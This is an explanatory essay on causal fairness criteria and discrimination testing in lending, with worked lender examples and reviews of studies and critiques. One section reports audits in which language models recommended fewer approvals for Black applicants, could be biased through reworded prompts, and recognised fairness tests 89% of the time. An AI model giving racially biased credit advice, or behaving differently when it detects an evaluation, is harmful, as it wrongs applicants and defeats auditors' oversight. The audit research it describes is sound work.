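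The calculation has three steps. Take a low-income applicant from group B at Lender 1, who has a 20% chance of approval.

1. Infer her background variables from what is known. Her low income means that U₁ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.
2. Change her group to A.
3. Recalculate. She would now have a high income if U₁ is below 0.7, which has a probability of 40%. Her chance of approval is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%.

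Lender 1 fails because changing the applicant's group would have raised her chance of approval from 20% to 54%. If the tester had changed her group but kept her low income, her chance would have risen only to 30%. Lender 2 also fails. It never approves a low-income applicant without reserves, but such an applicant from group B would have had a 45% chance of approval in group A. The definition assumes that it makes sense to speak of changing someone's race, which some researchers dispute.

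A lender can satisfy the criterion by using only variables that an applicant's group does not affect. If group affects income and savings, few useful variables remain, so Kusner and colleagues propose estimating the background variables and basing decisions on those. In the simplest models, this amounts to comparing a woman's income with other women's incomes.

A lender can forecast repayment perfectly and still fail a causal test of fairness. Suppose some employers won't hire members of group B, and people without jobs default more often. Group membership then affects repayment, and a lender that predicts repayment correctly carries the employers' prejudice into its own decisions. Calibration, by contrast, would require the lender's score to include the effect of group membership on repayment.

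Refused applicants in one group may also find it harder to qualify than those in another, even when a lender's decisions are equal across the groups. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical credit card company that approves everyone with an above-average income. Both groups have the same average income, but incomes are twice as spread out in one of them. The rule passes tests of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration, yet refused applicants in the group with more widely spread incomes need, on average, a pay rise twice as large to qualify.

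### Allowing some paths and closing others

Path-specific fairness is a more flexible criterion that applies only to the paths someone has judged unfair. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write it as

E[D_{Π,G,g′} | X] = E[D | X]

where Π is the set of unfair paths and D_{Π,G,g′} is the decision after changing group to g′ along those paths only. On every other path, the person keeps their actual group. Some versions of the criterion average over people who share only part of the file. If Π contains every path from group to decision, the formula becomes counterfactual fairness.

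If Π contains only the path from group to reserves to decision, the tester changes group in the equation for reserves but not in the equation for income. Lender 2 would approve 62% of group A instead of 72%, so it would fail the test by 10 points. It could close the path by ignoring reserves and approving, say, 85% of high-income applicants and 25% of low-income ones. It would make as many loans as before, to 67% of A and 55% of B, but lose any information reserves provide about the risk of default.

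In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) find that closing a path almost always makes predictions less accurate. They propose dividing the reduction in the gap by the increase in prediction error, which would let a lender compare this trade-off across paths.

### Business necessity as a link between parity and calibration

In US discrimination law, the business necessity defence against claims of disparate impact resembles a list of allowed paths. Plečko and Bareinboim use the idea of business necessity to connect demographic parity and predictive parity, two criteria that usually conflict. They treat predictive parity and calibration as one idea.

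Their procedure goes through the direct, indirect and spurious effects one at a time. If business necessity does not justify an effect, it must be zero in the lender's predictions. If business necessity does justify it, the effect on the predictions must equal the effect on the actual outcome:

effect of G on S = effect of G on Y

Suppose 85% of group A's applicants and 75% of group B's would repay, and that 6 points of this gap come through income and 4 through reserves. If a court accepted both paths, average scores should differ by 10 points, as they would with a calibrated score. If it accepted neither, average scores should be equal, which would be demographic parity. If it accepted income but not reserves, average scores should differ by 6 points.

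This adds a useful limit to path-specific fairness, which places no restriction on an allowed path. A lender whose scores differed by 12 points because of income would fail, even if the court allowed it to use income, because income accounts for only 6 points of the difference in repayment. But the procedure checks only average effects, and calibration requires more. Adding random noise to a calibrated score would leave every average effect unchanged while making the score less reliable for everybody.

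Plečko and Bareinboim tried the procedure on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They supposed that a court had allowed only differences due to age and sex. Changing a defendant's race from white to non-white, with all other recorded variables fixed, raised the predicted risk by about 6 percentage points but had no detectable effect on actual reoffending. They concluded that the tool violated the rule against disparate treatment.

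According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, COMPAS's developer said that several of the tool's risk factors are missing from this dataset. The 6 points could therefore be a penalty for race, like Lender 1's 10 points, or the effect of something unrecorded, like Lender 2's.

No useful score can meet both criteria while repayment differs between groups, so the conflict between them remains. The procedure turns the choice between the criteria into smaller questions about particular paths, which courts and legislators are used to answering. Plečko and Bareinboim leave those answers to law and social consensus.

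### Loan terms that affect repayment

Lenders also decide how much to lend and for how long, and a borrower with high instalments may default on a loan she could have repaid on easier terms. Many fairness studies nevertheless treat the size and length of a loan as facts about the applicant. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues, 2026) gives loan terms their own node in the graph, between the applicant's file and repayment, and adds an arrow from sex to the terms.

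One way to test for discrimination is to ask what terms each woman would have received as a man, both with the same file and with a file adjusted for everything that sex affects. The next step is to ask whether those terms would have changed the outcome. Researchers have applied this method to mortgage records from New York and Texas, to loans from the lender Home Credit, and to German Credit, a set of 1,000 loans often used to test fairness methods.

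| Data | Change in a woman's loan if she were a man, file adjusted | Same change, file unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages | +$30,000 | +$7,000 |
| Texas mortgages | +$19,000 | +$3,000 |
| Home Credit | +7,834 rupees | −797 rupees |
| German Credit | +272 marks | +133 marks |

These are median changes. In all four datasets, women received smaller loans than they would have as men, but most of the difference came from other things in their files.

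Smaller loans seem to have been easier to repay. Of the men who defaulted in the German data, 12.3% would have repaid on the terms they would have received as women, while only 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted on those terms. The figures for Home Credit were 2.5% and 0.05%. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that generous terms harmed some men, and that treating them like women would benefit both them and the banks. A model that satisfied equalised odds did not solve the problem, because it could only change who got a loan, not the terms.

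The German percentages fit a test sample with only 73 men who defaulted, in which case 12.3% is nine men. The conclusion also assumes that the bank chose the size of each loan. If men asked for larger loans, the difference partly reflects what customers wanted. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) draws a different graph for the same data. It treats the amount and length of the loan as an acceptable path from sex to credit risk, so it deliberately leaves in place an effect that the other study measures as possible discrimination. It tries to remove the direct effect of sex and the effect of sex through savings, housing and the applicant's current account.

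A more basic problem is that the German data do not record who was a woman. They combine sex and marital status in one variable, and the original documentation from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, labels each code male or female. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* explains that one code covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced. Nobody can separate the two groups, and a researcher who follows the documentation will count many single men as women. A corrected version, the repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns of "severe errors" in the coding of the widely used version.

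Studies have continued to use the old codes. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) uses them to sort applicants into men and women, and Majumdar and colleagues cite the original data. The sample is also limited to approved loans from 1973 to 1975, and defaults are far more common in it than they were in the bank's actual lending. The German results can show how a method works, but they are poor evidence that a bank treated men and women differently. The Home Credit results are free of the coding error, and the effect on repayment there is much smaller.

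### Whether counterfactual fairness is only demographic parity

To apply the causal criteria, a tester needs a graph, equations and assumptions about how applicants' lives would have differed had they belonged to another group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the result is hardly different from comparing approval rates. A counterfactually fair decision depends only on background variables, which are unrelated to group. The decisions must therefore have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity.

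Conversely, they argue that any rule that satisfies demographic parity also satisfies counterfactual fairness after a trivial relabelling. Such a rule approves both groups at the same rate, so group does not predict its output. If that output is relabelled as a background variable, a decision based on it alone does not change when group changes.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who helped propose the original criterion, replies that the first argument works only in a special case. The lender that considered only whether applicants were over 40 is a counterexample. It is counterfactually fair, because group does not affect age, but it approves 72% of A and 68% of B. The argument also does not cover path-specific fairness, which may leave some paths open.

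Silva's objection to the second argument is more serious. Calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that approves half of each group, but where every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group. The approval rates match, yet group membership determines every decision. The same data could also arise if group membership made no difference to anyone's decision.

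Most cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above their group's average, and incomes in each group follow a bell curve. A woman who earns one standard deviation more than her group's average gets a loan. Whether she would also have got one as a member of the other group depends on how closely people's actual incomes correlate with the incomes they would have had in the other group. If the correlation is 1, she would have. If it is 0.5, her chance is 72%, and if it is zero, 50%. Nobody can measure this correlation, even by experiment, because nobody's income can be observed both ways. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that such assumptions are generally impossible to test.

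Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem lets them choose the causal model under which demographic parity ensures counterfactual fairness. They do not claim that it does so under a model someone has already fixed. Silva has the stronger argument here, because a causal graph is meant to describe how the world works, and a graph that anyone can redraw to suit the decision no longer does that.

Their experiments do not settle the question either. Two simple methods for equalising predictions were fairer, more accurate and faster than three methods for counterfactual fairness. But Silva points out that one of the three only dropped race and sex from the inputs, which is the approach counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

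Part of their argument still holds and is useful. If group affects the file, nothing else is associated with group, and every path counts as unfair, then a lender with unequal approval rates can't be counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), a study of a famous case of apparent sex bias in university admissions, makes the same point and warns that demographic parity is vulnerable to Simpson's paradox.

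The earlier lender, which approved small loans more readily than large ones, could satisfy demographic parity while treating group B much worse at each loan size. If it approved 65% of B's applications for small loans and 30% of those for large ones, compared with 90% and 50% for A, both groups could still have an overall approval rate of 58%.

### When a causal criterion requires a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues accept that the causal criteria differ from demographic parity, but argue that lenders and colleges should not design their decisions to satisfy these criteria. In their main example, a college that enforces counterfactual fairness must admit all applicants with the same probability, regardless of test scores.

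The same reasoning applies to the two-band lender if group affects which band people end up in and anyone in either band might have been in the other band as a member of the other group. Suppose the lender approves all high-band applicants from A. As members of B, some of them would have been in the high band and some in the low band. Their chance of approval must still be 100%, so the lender has to approve everyone in both of B's bands. Some of those B applicants would have been in the low band as members of A, so the lender has to approve A's low band as well. If it can make only 1,100 loans, it must give all 2,000 applicants the same 55% chance.

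An alternative is to approve 540 high-band applicants from A, and all 400 high-band and 160 low-band applicants from B.

| | Lottery | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to A | 550 | 540 |
| Loans to B | 550 | 560 |
| Loans repaid, A | 446 | 486 |
| Loans repaid, B | 396 | 456 |
| Defaults, A | 104 | 54 |
| Defaults, B | 154 | 104 |

The alternative gives group B more loans in total, and in both groups more borrowers repay and fewer default. Decision-makers who care about repayment and about lending to group B would therefore all prefer it to the lottery, whatever weight they give to each goal. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions and for almost every distribution of files and outcomes, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness has an alternative that all such decision-makers would prefer.

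The lottery result has exceptions. If the model includes a variable that group does not affect, such as age, decisions may depend on that variable, though this could mean lending by age alone. Versions of path-specific fairness that compare people on only part of the file also avoid the lottery, though usually not the wider problem. And if changing group would shift everyone's score by the same amount, the lender could use two cut-offs that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such shifts are rare.

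Silva discusses the same kind of uniform shift as a strong assumption under which demographic parity can lead to counterfactual fairness. The two criticisms are closely related because both depend on whether people would keep their rank in the other group. If they would, a counterfactually fair lender can judge them against their own group, which comes close to demographic parity; otherwise, the lender may have to draw lots. A lender that adopts counterfactual fairness relies on an assumption about ranks that it can never check.

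The dominance result also has limits. It is based only on outcomes, so it leaves out an applicant's interest in how a lender judged her. The superior policies generally need different cut-offs for different groups, which US lenders can't lawfully use. The same kind of proof also works against ordinary equalised odds, so the problem is not unique to causal criteria.

Cases are hardest when the risk is real but its cause is unjust. Silva gives the example of a business owner from an ethnic minority in a prejudiced community. A counterfactually fair score would leave out the effect of the prejudice, but the business would still be more likely to fail, leaving the owner with the debt. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the loss.

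These objections concern causal criteria as rules for making decisions, and are much weaker against using causal effects to investigate a lender. A tester can report that Lender 1's approval rate is 10 percentage points lower for applicants from B than for other applicants with the same finances. The tester can do this without asking the lender to close every causal path from group to decision, and without knowing what anyone's income would have been had they belonged to a different group.

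## Measuring causal effects in experiments and loan records

We know that Lender 1 penalises members of group B by 10 percentage points at every income level only because we wrote its equations. We don't have equations for real lenders, so researchers have to estimate the effect. They can send a lender applicants who differ only in a signal of their group, or they can use records of real applications. Experiments need fewer assumptions, but loan records cover parts of lending that experiments rarely reach.

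### Testers and emails

In a paired test, two trained people with matching finances separately ask the same lender for credit. The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) describes 50 such pairs, each with one Black and one white tester. In 2023, each pair visited a different bank branch in Virginia or New York. The testers posed as owners of creditworthy small businesses and asked about financing. The CFPB gave the Black testers slightly stronger finances, so any financial difference should have favored them.

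Bank staff expressed interest in an application from 40% of white testers and 23% of Black testers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment* (2024). On a 16-point scale of encouraging and discouraging behaviour, white testers' visits averaged 9.56 and Black testers' visits 8.80. Staff discussed products the testers had not asked about, such as business credit cards, with 59% of Black testers and 39% of white testers. At one branch, an employee told a Black tester that his business was too small for any of the bank's small business loans, but encouraged a white tester with a business of the same size to apply for a line of credit.

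This evidence is suggestive, but not strong. Four of the ten main measures showed a statistically significant gap, but the CFPB used one-sided tests, which can detect only worse treatment of Black testers. If bank staff treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap in encouragement at least this large, in this direction, about 3% of the time. A two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction, would double this to 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The gap in unrequested products would remain significant, at about 4%. Eleven of the 18 testers also always worked with the same partner. If one partner was more talkative, that difference would recur in every pair of visits the two made.

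Emails remove such differences in manner, and researchers can send them in large numbers. In *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016) emailed mortgage loan originators, the salespeople who help customers apply. *Does a 'Black' Name Hurt Your Chances of Getting a Loan?*, an article on Credit.com, puts the number of lenders at more than 5,000. The researchers sent each originator two enquiries and signalled race with names strongly associated with one race in birth and census records. They also varied the wording and the credit score the sender mentioned.

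The share of originators who answered only the white client was 1.8 percentage points higher than the share who answered only the Black client. This is a net figure, so it doesn't mean that 1.8% of originators discriminate. If 100 out of 1,000 originators answered only the white client and 82 answered only the Black client, the difference would be 1.8 percentage points, whether most of them had missed an email by accident or some had favoured each race. In the same experiment, a Black-sounding name reduced replies about as much as a credit score 71 points lower.

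Originators don't approve or refuse loans, so it is unclear how much a missing reply matters. In *Does Differential Treatment Translate to Differential Outcomes for Minority Borrowers?*, Hanson, Hawley and Martin matched the replies to actual loans. Net differences in replies did not predict whether Black borrowers ended up with high-cost loans. However, Black borrowers were more likely to have a high-cost loan if their lender had been more responsive to Black clients in the experiment. Some lenders may answer Black customers promptly because they have expensive loans to sell.

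### Loan files with the race changed

Testers can give the same loan file repeatedly to a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, changing only the applicant's race. The model keeps no memory of earlier files, so the comparison is cleaner than one between two people who visit a lender. Lenders do not normally let such models decide loans on their own, so these tests show what might happen if they did.

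Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, sent each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo six times, once for every combination of stated race (Black or white) and three credit scores. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants. Lowering white applicants' credit scores by about 120 points would have reduced their approvals by the same amount. The researchers found similar patterns across eight models.

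In slides from 2026, Bowen and colleagues compare this result with the effects of weaker signals. For the city signal, they used the cities in each state with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents.

| Signal of race | Black–white gap in approvals | Black–white gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Name only | −1.3 points | +0.10 points |
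| City only | −0.3 points (could be chance) | +0.06 points |
| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | none | +0.14 points |

The instruction removed the gap in approvals but not the one in interest rates, so an audit needs to check both. The two gaps can even favor different groups. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked language models about a loan to "a Black man" or "a white man" with a given credit score. At low scores, Mistral v0.3 suggested higher interest rates for the Black man but was more confident about approving him.

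Newer audits that use only names to signal race have found little or no bias. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They found no racial gap in approvals or in the model's confidence. However, they could bias the model against Black applicants by having another language model rewrite the instructions, even when the new wording did not openly tell it to discriminate. Finding no bias under one prompt therefore doesn't show that the same model will be unbiased under another.

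In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and hospital patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Only the names in the requests varied. The models had to rate each case, make a yes-or-no decision or rank four cases. Chance alone would push about two of the 36 comparisons between groups past the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, and none of the gaps met it.

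They also calculated how large a gap they could have missed. For rankings of loan applicants, it was 0.132 places, about twice the racial gap an earlier study had found in decisions about charitable aid. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race they measured.

In the simplest version of the test, four files were identical except for the names, and the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran could get informative rankings only by mixing stronger and weaker files, which made the test's purpose harder to detect.

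*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that the direction of racial bias in hiring shifted between models from 2023 and those from 2024, and that only one of the 14 favoured white-sounding names. This does not show that newer models have stopped discriminating. Bowen and colleagues found the largest gap when race was stated outright, and a gap less than a sixth as large when only names signalled it. A fair comparison between old and new models would have to use the same files and the same signal of race.

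### What a changed name leaves out

All of these experiments measure the direct effect of a signal. Lender 1 would fail a paired test, but Lender 2 would pass if the testers had both the same income and the same cash reserves. The experimenter gives both testers the same file, which removes the differences between real files that produce Lender 2's gap.

Paired tests also miss the effect of proxies. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from one postcode, where 40% of group B and 5% of group A live. Two testers from different groups who give the same address will get the same answer, so the test won't detect the rule's unequal effect.

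Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point out that in a segregated city, changing an applicant's race but not their postcode may produce a profile that few real applicants have. They instead compare each applicant with the real member of the other group who has the most similar finances and the same recorded outcome. They do not claim that these matches are true causal counterfactuals.

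They also check whether a model relies on the same information for both people. In their example, a model approves two applicants with almost the same finances, but it bases one approval on credit score and income and the other on employment history and collateral. Comparing only the decisions would not reveal this difference.

An experiment's results also depend on the credit profiles it uses. In the study by Bowen and colleagues, the approval gap was 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores, compared with an average of 8.5. Well-qualified testers like the CFPB's could miss discrimination that mainly affects borderline applicants. The CFPB's testers also left before applying, so their visits provide no evidence about whether the bank would have approved them or what it would have charged.

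### What loan records have to contain

Loan records include borderline applicants and final decisions, but nobody gave these applicants matching files. To estimate direct and indirect effects, an analyst has to replace probabilities that nobody can observe with ones from the records:

direct effect = Σ [P(D = 1 | G = A, W = w) − P(D = 1 | G = B, W = w)] · P(W = w | G = A)

indirect effect = Σ P(D = 1 | G = B, W = w) · [P(W = w | G = A) − P(W = w | G = B)]

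W stands for the applicants' recorded finances, and the sums run over every combination of them. The first formula compares the approval rates of members of A and B with the same finances, then averages the gaps, weighting each by how common those finances are in A. The second applies B's approval rates to each group's finances and takes the difference. Statisticians call this mediation analysis.

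The formulas give the right answers only under certain conditions:

- No hidden factor influences group membership as well as finances or the decision.
- No hidden factor influences both finances and the decision.
- Both groups include people with each combination of finances.
- The records show people's finances as they were before the decision.

Even then, "direct" only means that an effect does not pass through the recorded finances. For example, if the records leave out reserves, the first formula includes Lender 2's path through reserves in the direct effect.

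A hidden factor that influences both finances and the decision can distort the results even if it is equally common in both groups. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants in each group have a steady job. A third lender approves everyone with a steady job and nobody else, so neither group nor debt affects its decisions. People with steady jobs tend to have less debt, and members of B tend to have more debt than members of A in similar jobs. The analyst's records include debt but not jobs.

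| | A: applied | A: approved | B: applied | B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 750 | 450 (60%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |
| High debt | 250 | 50 (20%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |

The formulas give a direct effect of 10 points in B's favour and an indirect effect of 10 points against B, when both should be zero. Members of B find it harder to keep their debts low, so those who manage it are more likely to have a steady job than members of A with equally low debts. The same is true among people with high debts. When the analyst compares people with the same debt, B's steadier employment looks like favouritism by the lender.

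An analyst with the lender's full file could avoid this mistake, because a hidden factor can affect the lender's decision only through something the lender sees. Here, the file would show who had a steady job. If software makes the decisions, the analyst can also rerun it on altered files. Cook and Kazinnik note that when a model always gives the same output for the same input, a tester can observe both what it decided and what it would have decided for an altered file. The analyst would still need assumptions about how group membership affected people's finances.

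The lender's file is less complete when people make the decisions, because a loan officer may react to an applicant's accent or appearance without recording it. Public data contain far less information, and even the confidential mortgage records that Bhutta and colleagues used include credit scores but lack some of the risk factors that underwriting software considers.

### Splitting New York's refusal gap

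Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, tried to separate direct and indirect effects using public HMDA data. The data cover 89,465 applications for conventional home purchase loans in New York State in 2022, 6,744 from Black applicants and the rest from white applicants. Lenders refused 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The decomposition uses a sample of 30,000 applications, in which the gap is 7.9 points.

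| Effect of being Black on refusals | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 points | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect | 6.1 points | 4.1 to 8.0 |

Debt relative to income accounted for 2.4 points of the indirect effect, credit scores for 1.6, income for 1.4 and the size of the loan relative to the property's value for 0.7. Rajamanickam concludes that about 77% of the gap reflects earlier inequality that shaped applicants' finances, and that the other 23% is a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. But even if the method is sound, the interval for the direct effect runs from about 1% to 46% of the gap.

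The method's central proof also has a flaw. Rajamanickam accepts that hidden factors, such as inherited wealth, influence both finances and refusals, and tries to allow for them by redefining the effects. The new definition gives a Black applicant finances drawn at random from those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods, whereas the usual one uses the finances she would have had if she had been white.

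This avoids one untestable assumption. But the proof requires the rate at which lenders would refuse people if they were given particular finances, and it substitutes the refusal rate among people who actually have those finances. The two rates are sure to match only if no hidden factor influences both finances and refusals, which is the assumption the method was supposed to avoid. In the example of the lender that approves people with steady jobs, all the paper's stated assumptions hold, yet the formula gives a direct effect of 10 points when the true effect is zero.

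The argument that 1.9 points is a lower bound also fails. It requires that Black applicants, had they been white, would have had worse finances on average than actual white applicants. Under the paper's own assumptions, both groups' finances would have the same distribution, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

Public HMDA data don't include credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate when a loan was approved and from the lender's stated reasons when it was refused. The inferred scores are therefore partly based on the decisions they are meant to explain.

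Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from white people and 100 from Black people, and refuses ten in each group for bad credit. It also refuses ten Black applicants with good credit because of their race, but gives "credit history" as the reason. An analyst with the true credit scores would find that the direct effect of race is 10 percentage points. An analyst who inferred bad credit from the stated reasons would conclude that 20 Black applicants had bad credit, and would count the whole 10 points as an indirect effect. Similarly, if a lender overcharged Black borrowers, their inferred scores would be worse than their real ones.

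Rajamanickam treats these errors as ordinary measurement noise, which is unrelated to the decision and would probably make the indirect effect look too small. But errors that depend on the decision can make the effect look too large, as in this example.

Rajamanickam also equates the direct effect with disparate treatment, but the direct effect includes every route that bypasses the four recorded financial variables, such as a difference in savings. Some or all of the 1.9 points could therefore arise without any lender considering race. The finding that most of the gap operates through applicants' finances is more credible because it agrees with what Bhutta and colleagues found using real credit scores.

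### Reporting a range

An analyst who can't rule out hidden factors can at least calculate how strong they would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. One common measure is the E-value:

E = r + √(r(r − 1))

Here r is the refusal rate including the effect, divided by the rate without it. Adding Rajamanickam's direct effect to the white refusal rate of 9.5% gives about 11.4%, so r is just under 1.2 and E is 1.68. A hidden factor could explain the whole effect if, among people with the same recorded finances, it were 1.68 times as common in Black applicants and made refusal 1.68 times as likely. Rajamanickam regards values of E well above 2 as a sign of a robust result. At the lower end of the interval, where the effect is 0.1 points, E is only about 1.1.

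Hidden factors can easily be stronger than this. Among high-income applicants at Lender 2, members of B are three times as likely as members of A to lack reserves (30% versus 10%), and lacking reserves makes refusal 11 times as likely (55% versus 5%).

An E-value doesn't protect against other errors, such as a causal graph with a missing arrow. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, tested this on data for 10,000 invented credit applicants that included a direct penalty based on gender. They estimated the share of applicants whose decisions would change if their gender changed along the forbidden paths. With the correct graph, the estimate was 43%. When they added a strong hidden factor, the lower end of the interval was still about 21%. But when they left out the arrow from gender to the decision, which amounts to assuming there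 is no direct discrimination, the estimate fell to 1.2%.

A more cautious analyst can use partial identification, which means reporting every value of an effect that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose a tester has only the approval rates by income that Lenders 1 and 2 share. The lender approves 72% of group A. If it had treated the same people, with the same finances, as members of group B, it might have approved anywhere from none to all of them. The direct effect could therefore be anywhere from −28 to 72 percentage points, but further assumptions narrow the range.

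| Assumptions | Possible direct effect |
|---|---|
| None | −28 to 72 points |
| The lender never favours group B | 0 to 72 points |
| The lender never favours group B, and at each income level A's unrecorded finances are at least as good as B's | 0 to 10 points |

The 10-point figure comes from B's approval rates of 80% for high earners and 20% for low earners. If A's unrecorded finances are at least as good as B's, the lender would approve at least 62% of A's applicants even if it treated them as members of B. The final range runs from the true effect at Lender 2 to the true effect at Lender 1.

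Stating the assumptions this way lets a critic reject one and see how the range changes. The last assumption would be false for the lender that approves people with steady jobs, because members of B were more likely to have a steady job than members of A with the same debt.

Real records have too many variables for an analyst to do this by hand. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents an algorithm that first finds the causal graphs compatible with the data. The analyst discards any that contradict established facts, such as a graph in which a risk score affects someone's age. For each remaining graph, the algorithm generates many models that fit the data but differ in their hidden factors, and calculates the effect in each. It then reports an interval that covers most of the results.

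Rho and colleagues tried the algorithm on the COMPAS reoffending data, but not on loans. With public mortgage data, the interval for the direct effect would probably be wide, and an analyst would need more of the lender's file to narrow it without stronger assumptions.

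## What it means to say that race caused a refusal

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, imagine a mortgage applicant called Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000 a year. An algorithm refuses her, though it would have approved her if she had earned $60,000. Whether it would also have approved her if she had been white depends on what else changes along with her race.

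Suppose the algorithm looks only at income. If we change Nora's race but hold the rest of her file fixed, she still earns $40,000 and the algorithm still refuses her, so race made no difference. But a white Nora might have gone to a better school, found a better job and earned $60,000. If we also change everything that race has shaped, the algorithm approves her, so race caused the refusal.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, call these two approaches *ceteris paribus* (all else equal) and *mutatis mutandis* (changing what needs to be changed). Experiments with altered names use the first, and counterfactual fairness uses the second. Courts have often preferred the first. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a US employment case quoted by Phenomenal World (2019), the court asked what the employer would have done if the employee's race had been different and everything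 else the same.

Philosophical accounts of counterfactuals don't settle the choice. On the best-known account, from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, we check whether Nora gets the loan in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is white. Those could be worlds where she still earns $40,000, as she does in ours, or worlds where she earns $60,000 because race affects people's incomes as it does in ours. Lewis gave some guidance on ranking worlds, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, but Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that it is unclear how to apply this to social facts.

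### The case against changing race alone

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute such as race can't be a cause in an experiment, because a person whose race changed would no longer be the same person. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks that researchers can get around the practical side of this problem. They can change the name on an application, much as the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up in a 1984 television sketch to see how New Yorkers would treat him.

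Kohler-Hausmann objects to the theory behind these experiments. To isolate the effect of race, a researcher compares two people who are identical in every other way. They can differ only in the signs of race, such as skin colour, names or speech, so the method treats race as nothing more than those signs. But most scholars and judges say they accept a constructivist view of race, which holds that slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created racial categories and gave the signs their meaning.

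If that view is right, changing the signs can also change how a loan officer reads the rest of a file. The officer might see a white woman earning $40,000 as someone at the start of her career, and Nora, with the same income, as someone who is unlikely to earn more. To the officer, the two applicants would then differ in more than race.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes an action and judges it, as "cruel" does. To apply it, we need an account of what racial categories are and a moral theory of what people owe one another, and a measured difference in treatment can't supply either. The article is about policing, but Kohler-Hausmann says the analysis extends to credit.

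This is a strong argument about what makes unequal treatment wrong, but a weaker one against measuring it. If the officer approves the white applicant and refuses Nora when their files are identical, the bank has treated two equal risks differently. The officer's different interpretations of the same $40,000 help explain how that happened. A tester can detect this difference in treatment without believing that race is only skin colour.

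Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a related argument against causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, meaning that a researcher could change any one causal mechanism without changing the others. In the well-known Berkeley graduate admissions case, the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments. The usual graph of this case has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, which represent separate mechanisms.

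Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this graph presents sex as a bodily trait that causes separate social facts. In their view, many of those facts partly constitute the category rather than result from it, meaning that they are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society. They propose diagrams of the features that make up a social group, to help people ask how the group's meaning would change if some of those features were different.

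In Nora's case, the argument might be that part of being Latina in her city is living with a history of exclusion from certain neighbourhoods. Her address would then be part of her race as well as information in her file. It would make no clear sense to change her race while keeping her address, or to split the approval gap into separate effects of race and address.

A tester can still rerun a lender's software on altered files, whatever race turns out to be, but nobody can check the links between race and the file that way. The argument is therefore a much bigger problem for estimates of indirect effects, which depend on those links, than for tests of the software. It also changes what a direct effect of zero would mean. If Nora's postcode partly constitutes her race, a lender that penalises the postcode is acting partly on her race, even if its software has no field for race.

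Kasirzadeh and Smart go further, arguing that changing a person's race in the way counterfactual fairness needs may be possible only if races are biological kinds, a view they consider scientifically outdated, and not if races are socially constructed or don't exist. Part of their criticism is mistaken, because they describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about a person the same, but Kusner and colleagues' definition recalculates everything that race affects. Alvarez and Ruggieri also complain that critics overlook this.

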